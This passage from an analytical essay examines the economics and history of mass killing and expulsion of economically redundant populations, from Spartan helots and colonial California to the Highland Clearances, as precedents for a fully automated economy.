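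In the last row of the table, the rulers gain nothing by killing people who can neither produce nor revolt, but they also gain nothing by feeding them. The model leaves out what people need to survive, so people in it can live on a share of zero. Real people with no wages, land or stipend would starve, and if the rulers could have fed them, this would be neglect. Peace in the model can therefore include a great many deaths.

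### The helots of Sparta

Esteban and colleagues give the example of the helots of ancient Sparta, conquered Greeks who farmed the land for Spartan citizens and greatly outnumbered them. Herodotus wrote that seven helots accompanied each Spartan to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. The helots were productive and threatening, as in the first row of the table. The Spartans did not exterminate them, but did not leave them in peace either.

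According to Thucydides, the Spartans once invited the helots to name those who had fought best for Sparta, as if to free them. About 2,000 were chosen, and they put on garlands and toured the temples. The Spartans then did away with them, and nobody knew how each man had died. Thucydides says the Spartans thought the first men to claim their freedom would be the most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt this story, which comes from an Athenian writing about a secretive enemy. Plutarch, citing Aristotle, reports that Sparta's magistrates formally declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not be a religious offence.

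If the story is true, it fits the model fairly well. Every dead helot meant less grain, so the Spartans had a reason to kill only some of them. A state that no longer needed its helots would not have had that reason to stop at 2,000. The story also shows that the model is simplified, because the model assumes a group's chance of winning depends only on its numbers. By choosing the boldest men, the Spartans could reduce the danger of revolt far more than by killing 2,000 at random, while losing the same amount of labour.

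### Guaranteed minimum shares

The most troubling result is that laws or treaties guaranteeing the weaker group a minimum share of income can give rulers more reason to kill the group. If the guaranteed share is more than the rulers would have paid anyway to prevent a revolt, it makes the group more expensive to leave alive but no more expensive to kill.

In the example with productive workers and rents of 20, the rulers voluntarily leave the weaker group the equivalent of 35 a year. Killing the group would cost them the equivalent of 45. A guarantee of 40 a year brings the rulers closer to killing, but they still lose less by sparing the group. If a treaty instead guarantees the group half of all income, it receives 60 a year, and the rulers would be better off killing it.

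When labour is worthless (β is zero), there is no such margin, because the rulers lose no output by killing. Any binding guarantee then makes killing profitable, even if the people killed pose no threat. In the last row of the table, a guaranteed income of 1 a year would raise the rulers' gain from 0 to 10. A basic income for people whose work is not needed is such a guarantee if the rulers would not have paid it by choice.

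The events before the Rwandan genocide are at least consistent with this. The Arusha Accords of August 1993 promised the Tutsi-led rebels 40 per cent of the soldiers and half the officers in a merged army, as well as seats in the cabinet. The genocide began eight months later. But the country had been at war since 1990, extremists had been preaching hatred of Tutsi for years, and the killing started after someone shot down the president's plane. We therefore cannot tell from the sequence of events how much the promised shares contributed.

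The result also requires someone who can make the rulers pay people but can't stop the rulers from killing them. Foreign mediators can be in that position if they can threaten to withhold aid but have few troops on the ground. A working constitutional state usually isn't, because the courts and police that enforce pensions would also prosecute a minister who had pensioners killed to save money.

Statistical work supports this distinction. *What Drives State-Sponsored Violence?* (Freire and Uzonyi 2018) tested 40 possible predictors of mass killing in 177 countries between 1945 and 2013. Few still predicted killing when the other variables in the analysis changed, but governments under tighter constraints did kill less, and wealthy, stable democracies tended to avoid mass killing. So limits on what a government may do to people seem to protect them, even if a guaranteed income alone might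 not. Under full automation, the safety of people on a guaranteed income would depend mainly on whether the institutions behind it could also punish the people who control the machines.

A limit on killing can also fail. Suppose labour is worthless and foreign powers would intervene if the rulers killed more than 20 of the 50 people in the weaker group. Killing 20 reduces the group's share of the population, and so its chance of winning a revolt, from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The cost of preventing a revolt falls from 75 to about 56, so the rulers still have a reason to kill as many as the limit allows. In their 2016 chapter, Esteban and colleagues conclude that judging limits on killing or minimum standards for defeated minorities requires looking at the country's economy and social divisions.

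### What the model leaves out

In these calculations, the rulers lose only output by killing. In practice, they and many of the people whose help they need may think it wrong. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler 2016), a review of the statistical literature, cites research on Bosnia and Rwanda which found that leaders had difficulty using regular soldiers to kill civilians and instead recruited thugs, some of them straight from prison. Another study in the review estimates that about 10 per cent of the perpetrators in Rwanda caused 83 per cent of the deaths. A government may therefore need only a small number of willing killers, but it has to find them. The model treats each group as a single person who decides and acts, so it does not account for soldiers who refuse to kill.

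Upkeep has the opposite effect. If rulers feel obliged to keep people alive, or fear disease and disorder if they don't, each unproductive person is an expense, which gives rulers a motive to kill even people who cannot revolt. This motive is stronger when upkeep is high relative to the rulers' income. A poor government in a famine may be unable to feed everyone, whereas a very rich automated state could perhaps do so with a tiny part of what its machines produce. In the basic model, however, greater wealth only increases the danger, because it makes power more valuable to capture.

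Rulers have goals besides income, so the model cannot explain a government that kills its most productive subjects because it believes they are traitors or vermin. It also leaves out the family ties, school friendships and shared religion that might lead rulers to spare people even at some loss to themselves.

### What the data show

Esteban and colleagues tested the theory on mass killings between 1960 and 2007. By Hoeffler's account, the risk was higher in countries that had a large income from oil or produced diamonds. It was also higher during civil wars and in the year after a mass killing. The level of democracy had no robust relationship with the risk. When they compared ethnic groups instead of countries, they found that groups whose home region produced oil or diamonds were more likely to be victims.

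The results for oil match the model's prediction. Diamonds fit it less well, because people often dig them out of riverbeds by hand, which takes a lot of labour.

An obvious weakness is that there are few cases. *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019) conservatively estimates that mass atrocities have killed about 100 million people since 1900, but these deaths are concentrated in a small number of episodes. Rohner counts about 50 since the Second World War. With so few, changing which episodes are included could noticeably change the results.

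The national comparison also lacks country fixed effects, which would compare each country only with itself at other times. Without them, the result could reflect some lasting difference between oil states and other states that the data do not record, such as how colonial powers drew their borders. But fixed effects would discard every country that never had a mass killing, and oil wealth changes slowly, so little would be left to compare. The paper's analysis of ethnic groups is meant to address this, because it can compare an oil-rich group with others under the same government. Rohner defends this approach in general because national institutions are the same for everyone within a country. The group analysis also has many more observations, although several groups attacked by one government in one war are hardly independent cases.

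Nobody has a good measure of β for most of these countries. The nearest substitute is income per head, which includes the oil revenue that the theory treats separately. Esteban and colleagues partly correct for this by including oil in the same analysis. Applying the results to AI raises a larger problem, because rich countries in the historical data mostly also have productive workers, stable governments and elections, and income per head reflects all of these together. A fully automated state would be rich while its people's labour was worthless, and there are almost no examples of that apart from a few oil states.

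The evidence on oil itself is mixed. Hoeffler reports that José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol found no significant relationship between resource income and genocide from 1960 to 1999. Marie Besançon, using the same data source for nearly the same years, found some evidence that resources increase the risk. Chiara Querido's study of African governments found more violence against civilians where there was oil or riverbed diamonds, and more deaths in countries that produced both oil and diamonds. None of these results establishes a cause. Mass killing can damage the rest of an economy and so increase oil's share of GDP, which could explain part of the relationship.

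Hoeffler also points out that rebels commit much of the violence against civilians, and that in Africa they seem to kill more civilians than government forces do. A theory about rulers who want to keep the oil money does not explain this well, because oil companies usually deal with governments and stay out of rebel territory.

Her own explanation is that armies at war depend on civilians for food, shelter, recruits and information. A government or rebel force with money from oil or a foreign sponsor needs less of this help, so it has less reason to treat civilians well. One study she reviews found that rebels with foreign state funding were more violent towards civilians. Another found no such effect for rebels funded by gemstones or drugs. This explanation also links killing to a loss of dependence, but the dependence is on support in a war. People can provide that support even if their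 ordinary work is worth nothing. The oil results are consistent with both explanations.

The part of the model about threats has better support. According to Hoeffler, about 93 per cent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during wars within a country. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that governments were more likely to kill on a massive scale when they faced strong guerrillas with a lot of civilian support. But civilians may also have supported the guerrillas because the government was already killing them.

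*Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) uses a much lower threshold for mass killing, counting any case in which a government intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians. By this measure, just under half of all uprisings with maximal aims, such as overthrowing the government, led to mass killing. The risk depended strongly on how people resisted. Nonviolent movements were safest when they had no foreign material aid and persuaded soldiers to defect. The model does not distinguish peaceful resistance from armed resistance, because any leverage in it comes from the chance of winning a war. If peaceful resistance is safer, people whose work has lost its value could have some leverage with less danger than the model implies.

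In the ethnic data, groups living on fertile soil were more likely to be victims. This does not fit the idea that productive people are safer, because good soil makes a farmer's work more productive. But good soil also makes the land more valuable to others, and a killer who takes the land can bring in other people to farm it.

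## Conquests that wanted land and conquests that wanted labour

Colonisers may want a country's people as workers, or may want them gone. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe built a theory on this difference. In colonies such as British India, a few officials and traders lived off the work of a large native population and so had reason to keep it alive. In settler colonies such as Australia, the settlers came to stay and wanted the land. Wolfe argued that they therefore followed a "logic of elimination".

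He used "elimination" to include driving people out, confining them to reserves, and taking their children to raise as whites, as well as killing. Most of these are forms of exclusion, so his theory predicts that people on coveted land will lose their place there but will only sometimes be killed.

According to *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013), settlers usually try to make the natives work, but in most industries they soon give up. Captives can escape to friends nearby, imported diseases kill many of them, and it is awkward to depend on people one is trying to displace. So settlers bring in workers from elsewhere. Planters in Queensland shipped in Fijians to avoid relying on local Aboriginal people, while colonists in Fiji called the Fijians unfit for work and imported Indians. In the American South, some 70,000 Choctaws, Cherokees and others lost their land to make way for white settlement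 and cotton. Planters needed a great deal of labour to work that land, but they did not need it from the people who already lived there, because they moved in hundreds of thousands of Black slaves.

If Wolfe is right, native people should be safest where colonisers can't get other workers, and in more danger once other workers arrive or native people's land becomes more valuable. The model in the previous section suggests that resistance can also trigger killing. The dates of the killing can help to distinguish between these explanations.

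Schayegh (2024) points out in *Settler colonial studies* that scholars in Wolfe's tradition generally count a place as a settler colony only if settlers became the majority and won independence. That definition makes the theory almost impossible to disprove, because it leaves out the places where native people remained the majority. Wolfe, for example, called South Africa a colony with settlers, not a settler colony. A fairer test would classify colonies by what colonisers wanted at the time.

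### California, 1846–1873

American forces took California from Mexico in 1846. Perhaps 150,000 Indians lived there, and only about 14,000 other people, so ranchers depended on Indians for nearly all farm work. According to Madley (2014), *Unholy Traffic in Human Blood and Souls*, the new military government did not want to disrupt the ranches, so it let Indians choose an employer but not leave one without permission. Magistrates could arrest any who were unemployed.

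The discovery of gold in 1848 increased the demand for labour and the value of the land. It also brought immigrants, and the non-Indian population reached about 95,000 by the end of 1849 and more than 362,000 in 1860. The Indian population had fallen to perhaps 35,000 by 1860 and perhaps 30,000 by 1870.

The state took part in both the forced labour and the killing. An 1850 law allowed any white person to pay a convicted Indian's fine and make him work it off. It also required courts to hire out Indian "vagrants" to the highest bidder for up to four months. Other laws barred Indians from testifying against whites in criminal cases and from buying guns. In 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect a war of extermination that would last until the Indians were extinct. Legislators voted roughly $1.5 million for militia expeditions during the 1850s, and Congress later repaid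 much of it.

In Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, Madley says that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 Indians between 1846 and 1873, many of them in more than 370 massacres. Indians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians. Vigilantes killed at least 6,460 of the Indians. Madley, quoted in Erin Blakemore's History.com article, thinks the militia encouraged the vigilantes by showing that the state would reward such killings rather than punish them.

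In northern California the demand for labour was often the reason for the killing, though on Wolfe's theory it should have restrained it. Gangs attacked villages, killed the adults and sold the children. In 1862 an army captain reported that some citizens planned to make a business of killing the men and selling the women and children for $37.50 each. He calculated that a village with ten women and twenty children would bring in $1,125. The men could have worked too, but they were harder to hold and more likely to fight. At one trial a witness defended two kidnappers by saying that they were finding homes for orphans, and that he knew the parents were dead because he had killed some of them himself.

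Madley calls many of these workers "disposable". Californians rarely paid more than $200 for an Indian and often paid less than $50, whereas a slave in the South could cost well over $1,000. Buyers could get more captives from the hills, and immigrants kept prices down by competing for the same work. Much as on the sugar islands, cheap replacements gave owners little reason to keep workers alive. In 1849 a rancher named Benjamin Kelsey took between 50 and 100 Pomo and Wappo men to the gold fields. He sold the supplies to other miners, fell ill and went home without the men. Probably no more than ten got back alive. In Los Angeles, vineyard owners paid their Indian workers in brandy on Saturday, the marshal arrested them for drunkenness, and the town sold them again on Monday. The town's Indian population fell from 3,693 in 1850 to 219 in 1870.

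Even so, farmers did need workers. Magliari (2012), in *Free State Slavery*, concludes that bound Indians were essential to California's rise as a farming state, though they were never a majority of its rural workers. But many white miners wanted Indians out of the diggings because they saw a ranch owner with fifty unpaid workers as unfair competition. One miner recalled the killings around Coloma as terrible but thought they had helped replace a system of "proprietors and peons" with free labour. Like the Jews of medieval Strasbourg, the Indians were useful to one part of society and rivals to another.

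The timing fits Wolfe's theory only in part. Land was becoming more valuable and other workers were arriving throughout the decline, as he would expect. But most of the decline came before 1860, while demand for Indian labour was still strong, so a lack of demand for their work does not explain the deaths. Resistance set off some of the worst attacks. In late 1849, Pomo workers killed Kelsey's brother Andrew and his partner Charles Stone, who had starved and whipped them. The following May, soldiers who came to avenge the two men killed at least 60 Pomo, and possibly several hundred, on an island in Clear Lake.

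Losing their economic importance may even have helped the surviving Indians after 1863, when legislators began to repeal the labour laws. Madley suggests that employers put up less resistance to ending Indian servitude because Indians had become such a small part of the workforce.

The documented killings amount to between 8 and 13 per cent of the total fall in population, and illness and hunger caused many of the other deaths. Wolfe's critics can reasonably say that disease caused much of what he attributes to the desire for land, but the two causes were connected. A lecture summary, USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, reports that by 1860 workers on the Round Valley reservation were getting between 160 and 390 calories a day, although the reservations owned hundreds of cattle. People that hungry die of diseases they might otherwise survive, and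 they have few children. The reservation's managers withheld food they had, which was at least neglect.

### German South West Africa, 1904–1908

Officials in German South West Africa, now Namibia, said openly that they needed the people their own army was destroying. Lumen Learning's *Germany and the Herero* gives a figure of about 80,000 Herero, who lived by herding cattle, when German rule began, though nobody had counted them. A cattle plague killed most of their herds in 1897, and they lost land and many of the remaining animals to German traders and settlers. In 1903 they learned that the government planned to put them in reserves.

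The Herero rose in January 1904 and killed more than a hundred settlers, nearly all of them men. In a letter to the governor, Theodor Leutwein, that March, their paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, complained about killings rather than land. He wrote that whites, especially traders, kept killing Herero and that the authorities never made the killers pay more than some small livestock for a life.

Leutwein wanted to defeat the uprising and then negotiate. He wrote that he disagreed with "those fanatics" who wanted to destroy the Herero, because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and above all as labourers. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani, cited in Wikipedia's *Herero and Namaqua genocide*, thinks most of the opposition to annihilation came from officials who saw the Herero as workers. But the German government had given command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha, who believed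 in crushing African peoples with "streams of blood and streams of money".

In August 1904, Trotha's troops attacked the Herero at the Waterberg, a plateau where tens of thousands had gathered with their cattle. Most of the Herero broke out east into the Omaheke desert. The soldiers drove them further in and occupied the waterholes along its edge, killing them in large numbers, mostly by thirst. On 2 October Trotha proclaimed that his men would shoot every Herero man found inside the German borders, armed or not, and would drive women and children back or fire on them.

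Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow urged the Kaiser to withdraw the order. He argued that it was un-Christian and unworkable, and that it would ruin the colony's economy and damage Germany's reputation. The Kaiser gave way in December, when most of the victims were already dead. The army put the survivors in camps and made them build railways and harbour works. By the army's own count, about 7,700 of some 17,000 prisoners had died by March 1907. The dead included many Nama, a people from the south who had joined the war in October 1904. The German Historical Institute's edition of Trotha's extermination order (1904) estimates that 80 per cent of the Herero died before the deaths in the camps. A census in 1911 counted about 15,000 Herero.

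The settlers were soon short of workers, as Leutwein had feared. Under regulations of 1907, Africans had to carry numbered passes, could not own land or cattle without permission, and could be punished for having no job. These rules did not produce enough workers, so employers recruited Ovambo men from the far north, which the Germans barely controlled, and others from the Cape, especially after a railway worker found diamonds near the coast in 1908.

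So Herero labour had not lost its value when the killing began. Land had been gaining value for years, but the Germans had mostly acquired it through purchase, debt and treaties. They confiscated the rest only in 1905, after the massacre. The white population grew from about 4,700 in 1903 to almost 15,000 in 1913. The killing began when it did because the Herero rose, and the demand for land helps to explain why they rose and who profited afterwards.

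It does not fully explain why Trotha went on killing people who were already beaten. The historian Isabel Hull argues in *Absolute Destruction* (2005) that German officers were trained to seek total victory in a single battle, and that when they failed to win one at the Waterberg, they pursued total victory by increasingly extreme means. On her account, neither land nor labour was the army's main concern.

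Trotha also didn't bear the colony's overall loss from the killing. It fell on ranchers, mine owners and civilian officials, who had no authority over him. An economy's need for labour protects workers only if the people who bear the loss can overrule those who command the soldiers. The previous section's model rules out this problem by treating each group as a single decision-maker.

### Removals to the homelands in South Africa

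Apartheid South Africa came closest to having an official policy on surplus people. From the 1950s its white government turned the old African reserves, about 13 per cent of the country, into ten ethnic "homelands". It treated every African as a citizen of one of them, including people who had never been there. Africans needed a permit, a job contract or long-standing residence rights to stay in a white area for more than 72 hours. The police arrested hundreds of thousands of people a year for breaking these pass laws.

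A South African government circular of 1967 stated that Africans were in white areas only for as long as they offered their labour there, and were to leave once they were "no longer fit for work or superfluous in the labour market". It listed the old, the disabled, widows and women with dependent children among the people to resettle. *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire* adds that the state also sent the politically "undesirable" to rural dumping grounds. Meanwhile, mines, factories and farms kept hiring. Many men worked in the cities on yearly contracts and left their families in the homelands, so employers could pay them less than it cost to house and raise a family in town.

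The Surplus People Project, a group of activists and researchers, estimated that the state moved about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1982. Haysom (1984) gives its main categories:

| Reason for removal | People moved |
|---|---|
| Evictions from white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| "Black spots" and consolidation of the homelands | 614,000 |
| Relocation from towns | 730,000 |
| Group Areas Act (racial zoning of towns) | 834,000 |

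Clearances of squatter camps and of land for dams and military sites account for most of the rest. The project estimated that another 1.77 million people were still under threat of removal. According to South African History Online, the government admitted only that almost two million Black people had moved since 1960, far fewer than the project counted.

The categories had different causes. Farm evictions, the largest category, are the clearest case of labour losing its value, because white farmers were buying tractors and harvesters and no longer wanted tenants who worked in exchange for their plots. The state cleared "black spots" because it wanted the land, which Africans held in areas it had declared white. Many of the people whom officials moved out of the towns still worked there. The state rebuilt their townships just inside a homeland and had the workers commute by bus. The Group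 Areas removals mostly affected Indians and people of mixed descent, and served to segregate the cities. Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals* notes that they also helped the government divide and control communities as resistance grew.

Nobody knows how many people died because of the removals. Many African deaths were never registered, and official statistics left out the four homelands that South Africa declared independent between 1976 and 1981. *Uprooting Poverty* (1989), by Francis Wilson and Mamphela Ramphele, discusses surveys from the early 1980s which suggest that roughly 100 of every 1,000 African babies, and more in some rural areas, died before their first birthday, compared with about 12 of every 1,000 white babies. The documentary *Last Grave at Dimbaza* (1974) shows a resettlement camp in the Ciskei with rows of children's graves, some dug in advance.

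The government had good reason to expect hardship. A commission it had appointed reported in 1954 that the reserves could support just over two million people, but seven million were living there by 1971, according to Kawa's *The failure of the Bantustans or homelands*. By sending people there without enough food, water or clinics, the government both excluded and neglected them.

But there was no mass killing in South Africa on the scale of the other two cases. The African population nearly doubled between 1960 and 1980, whereas the California Indians and the Herero each lost about four-fifths of their people. Respect for African lives among white South Africans does not explain the difference. At Sharpeville in 1960, the police shot 69 people dead at a protest against the pass laws.

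One likely reason is that whites, only about a fifth of the population, could not run the economy alone. The people they called surplus were the mothers, children and retired parents of the people they employed, so a massacre in the homelands would have put the mines and factories at risk. Workers also sent part of their wages home, which kept many relatives alive. Foreign opinion may have helped a little. Cultural Survival reported in the 1980s that officials had held off removing families at Badplaas, possibly because they feared bad publicity.

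Surplus people in South Africa had some indirect protection because the state still needed their relatives' work. The unemployed might be protected in the same way if AI replaced only part of a workforce, but if it replaced nearly everyone, few families would have a member whose work mattered to the elite.

### Colonisers who used up the labour they wanted

Wolfe's theory implies that people are fairly safe where colonisers want their labour, but Hispaniola, the first large Spanish colony in the Americas, is a counterexample. The Spaniards forced the native Taíno to mine gold, according to The New York Review of Books. The historian Andrés Reséndez points out in *The Other Slavery* (2016) that smallpox, the usual explanation for the Taíno's deaths, reached the island only in 1518. By then about 11,000 Taíno were left, from perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 in 1492. The early figures are guesses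 and other diseases may have arrived sooner, but overwork and hunger clearly killed a great many. As the Taíno died, the Spaniards raided the Bahamas for replacements, and then imported Africans.

Schayegh gives the Congo Free State as another counter-example. King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned it from 1885 to 1908, and its managers used extreme violence to make people work. Several hundred thousand people died, perhaps millions. Few Europeans settled there, so this was not a campaign to clear land. Schayegh concludes that exploitation and elimination overlap, because a coloniser who sees people only as bodies to use will also treat them as dispensable.

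Scarritt (2024), in *Extractive Labor*, goes further and argues that colonial elites wanted lasting inequality even more than they wanted land. He compares early colonial Peru with what became the United States. Elites in these colonies used race to mark some workers as expendable. This explains why employers might destroy workers they need, but it explains less well why the death toll varied so much between colonies, since elites nearly everywhere want to keep their position. Differences in the cost of replacing workers probably explain more of that variation. Slaves in the United States were expensive after Congress banned imports in 1808, and their numbers kept growing, whereas Leopold's agents paid nothing for the people they forced to gather rubber.

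The theory also doesn't easily explain why settlers killed fewer people in some places where they wanted land just as much. Schayegh notes that Canada and New Zealand had some violence of this kind, but less than Australia and the United States. In Canada, fur traders relied on native trappers for two centuries before most farmers came, which fits Wolfe's emphasis on labour. New Zealand's settlers had no such need for Māori labour. But the Māori had muskets, built earthwork forts that could withstand artillery, and fought British troops to a standstill several times in the 1840s and 1860s. They still lost most of their land through purchase and confiscation.

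## Workers and tenants made redundant in peacetime

Conquerors had few social ties to the people whose land they took. The closest precedents for losing work to technology come from England, the Scottish Highlands and the American South, where landowners and employers stopped needing large numbers of people in their own country in peacetime. None of these cases ended in mass killing. Elites' responses ranged from paying people a weekly allowance to burning the roofs off their houses.

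### Weavers and farm labourers in England

Enclosure turned open fields and commons, where some villagers could graze a cow or gather fuel, into private farms. Parliament passed about 4,000 enclosure acts between 1750 and 1850. The economic historian George Boyer thinks older histories overstate how much these acts created a landless rural poor, because later research found that only a small share of labourers had common rights and that the south-east had little open common left by 1750. Enclosure clearly hurt those who did have such rights. But enclosed grain farms still needed many workers, so enclosure mainly took away labourers' alternative to wages rather than making them redundant.

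Machines made many textile workers redundant. The Luddites, who broke machinery between 1811 and 1817, were mostly skilled men such as stocking knitters, cloth finishers and handloom weavers. The government made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent about 12,000 troops against them, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (Skidelsky, 2023) puts the later loss at 250,000 handloom jobs between 1820 and 1860. Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage but did not get one, and the economist Nassau Senior advised them to leave the trade. The trade seems to have shrunk largely because young people stopped entering it, while many older weavers stayed at their looms for less and less pay. Nobody counted how many weavers died of hunger or of the illnesses that come with it.

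On farms, the most important machine was the thresher, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In the autumn of 1830, labourers across southern and eastern England smashed these machines, burned hayricks and sent farmers threatening letters signed in the name of the mythical "Captain Swing".

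Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers and a series of farm surveys for threshing machines, and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and nearly double that, 26.1 per cent, in parishes with one. The difference in winter unemployment was fairly small, at 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere.

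Farmers may have avoided buying threshing machines where they feared unrest, which would hide part of the machines' effect on rioting. Machines and riots may also have had a common cause. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, but before 1830 they had been about as restless as other parishes. This is good evidence that the machines were one cause of the riots.

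The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil-based estimate is more than six extra riots for each machine, although the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably so high because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements mentioning one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, each real machine would account for less than one riot.

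The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost his winter work could more easily find another job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Both comparisons rest on simple correlations, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

The rioters are not known to have killed anyone. The Peel Web's *Rural Unrest in the 1830s* lists 1,976 trials. Judges passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities hanged 19 people, transported 505 to Australia and imprisoned 644. Another 800 were acquitted or bound over to keep the peace. Beckett's *Swing riots* gives 481 transported, probably the number who sailed.

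Unrest continued after these sentences, which historians used to think had ended the movement. In *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, Griffin (2009) returned to the archives for the south-east and found far more arson in 1831 than in any year before the riots. The labourers also had some success, as many farmers did not bring the machines back for years, according to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's *Captain Swing* (1969).

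### Who gained from the Reform Act

The riots also influenced national politics. In March 1831 a bill to widen the franchise passed the House of Commons by one vote, 302 to 301, and the government called an election to get a bigger majority. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. The share of seats held by the reforming parties, the Whigs and Radicals, rose from 43 per cent in 1830 to 57 per cent in 1831. That share was about 14 percentage points higher in constituencies with more than one riot nearby than in similar constituencies with one or none. The same comparison shows no clear difference in the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots.

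The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from there to isolate the rioting that was unrelated to local politics. This gave a larger estimate of the effect. The estimate could still be misleading if travel time affected the vote in some other way, but travel time did not predict the 1830 result.

These results support the theory that elites widen the franchise out of fear, but the people they feared did not get the vote. The act raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, mainly by adding better-off householders and tenant farmers. Most farm labourers had to wait until 1884. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the members of Parliament who voted in March 1831 and found that violent unrest in towns had some influence on them but rural unrest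 had none. So the labourers seem to have frightened nearby voters into supporting a reform that excluded the labourers themselves. One motive for the reform was to keep the middle classes from siding with the poor.

### What the Poor Laws paid, and why

From 1601, every English parish had to tax property to support people who could not support themselves. By the late seventeenth century, many parishes paid most of their regular weekly pensions to people aged 60 or over. These pensioners were of little economic use to anybody, but parishes went on supporting people like them for generations. All poor relief cost slightly less than 1 per cent of national income in 1696.

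In the later eighteenth century, relief also went to healthy men whose wages no longer fed their families. The best-known scheme was the scale that magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted in 1795. When a large loaf cost a shilling, the scale guaranteed a man 3 shillings a week, plus 1s 6d each for his wife and children. A couple with two children could count on 7s 6d, not much less than a farm labourer's usual wage, and the figure rose with the price of bread. According to Boyer, parishes mostly used such scales only in years when food was expensive. Many also paid a small weekly sum to labourers with four or more young children, and supported men who had no work in winter. Spending on relief reached 2.7 per cent of GDP in 1818–20, a far larger share than on the continent.

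Landowners and farmers had a selfish reason to pay for poor relief. In an article for Econlib, Boyer explains that a grain farmer needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, and had to keep them from moving away in between. He could employ them all year or pay them enough at harvest to last until spring. It was cheaper to lay them off and let the parish feed them, because shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farmers also paid the poor tax. If a farmer paid 40 per cent of his parish's tax, each shilling of relief for his own idle workers cost him less than fivepence. Large property holders had up to six votes each in parish elections, so they could usually get the parish to support their laid-off workers.

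The regional pattern fits Boyer's explanation. In 1802–03, relief came to more than 22 shillings per inhabitant in Sussex but less than 5 in Lancashire, which had factory work and livestock farms that needed labour all year. The historian Steven King attributes such differences more to local attitudes to welfare. If Boyer is right, much of the relief was paid to keep workers available until farmers needed them again in August, so it is weak evidence about how elites treat people they will never need again. The old people's pensions are better evidence, but only for a small group that was cheap to support and had relatives and neighbours in the parish.

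Guaranteed relief also gave property owners a reason to get rid of people. An act of 1662 let parishes send away newcomers who seemed likely to need support. According to the Victorian Web, some landowners demolished empty houses to reduce the population on their land, and hired labourers from neighbouring parishes, where other people paid the poor tax. Rulers in the model of mass killing have a similar incentive, but these landowners responded by demolishing houses rather than killing people.

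Fear after the Swing riots helped bring about the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, the "New Poor Law". Its supporters wanted healthy people to get help only inside a workhouse, where conditions were to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. Real spending on poor relief per head fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841. But many districts kept paying people in their own homes, and about a tenth of the population still received relief each year between 1850 and 1870.

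Thomas Malthus had wanted to phase out poor relief. The royal commission behind England's 1834 Poor Law rejected this, writing that denying help to people in danger of perishing was "repugnant to the common sentiments of mankind". There is no reliable total for deaths caused by the law's cuts to relief. In 1845, investigators found that hungry inmates at the Andover workhouse were gnawing the rotten bones they had to crush for fertiliser. Even so, England kept a minimum of relief that prevented mass starvation, while Ireland, under the same Parliament, had a catastrophic famine in the same decade.

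### The Highland Clearances

Until the British army crushed the last Jacobite rising in 1746, a Highland chief's tenants were also his soldiers, so having more of them made him safer. Afterwards the government disarmed the clans and abolished the chiefs' private courts, and the chiefs became ordinary landlords who wanted rent. Sheep farmers could pay far more than families who grew oats and kept a few cattle. Between the 1760s and the 1850s, landlords removed tens of thousands of tenants from their land.

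At first many landlords wanted to clear the glens but keep the people. They moved tenants to plots on the coast, called crofts, which were too small to live on, so that the tenants would have to fish or gather kelp, a seaweed burned to make alkali for soap and glass. Kelp was very profitable during the wars with France. When Highlanders began leaving for America in large numbers, landowners supported an 1803 act regulating passenger ships. Its stated purpose was to protect emigrants, but it also made the voyage much more expensive.

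Kelp prices collapsed after the wars, when cheaper alkali became available, and the crofters lost their economic value. Landlords who had tried to stop emigration now paid for it. After blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846, landlords and charities helped more than 16,000 people leave within about ten years. Some had no real choice. In 1851, John Gordon of Cluny shipped some 1,700 tenants from South Uist and Barra to Quebec, where they arrived with almost nothing. Witnesses described his agents chasing and tying up people who refused to board.

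The most notorious removals took place earlier, on the Sutherland estate, where landlords and their agents moved perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 people between 1807 and 1821. Agents burned the roof timbers so that families could not return. One agent, Patrick Sellar, stood trial in 1816 over deaths including that of a bedridden woman of nearly a hundred. A jury of mostly landowners and professional men acquitted him.

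No one knows how many people died because of the Clearances. Direct killings were rare, and exposure, hunger, and disease on the emigrant ships killed many more. The potato blight could have been far deadlier, but the population at risk was fairly small, and churches, charities, the government and some landlords sent food. Tom Devine studied parish and estate records for *The Great Highland Famine* (1988) and found that very few people starved.

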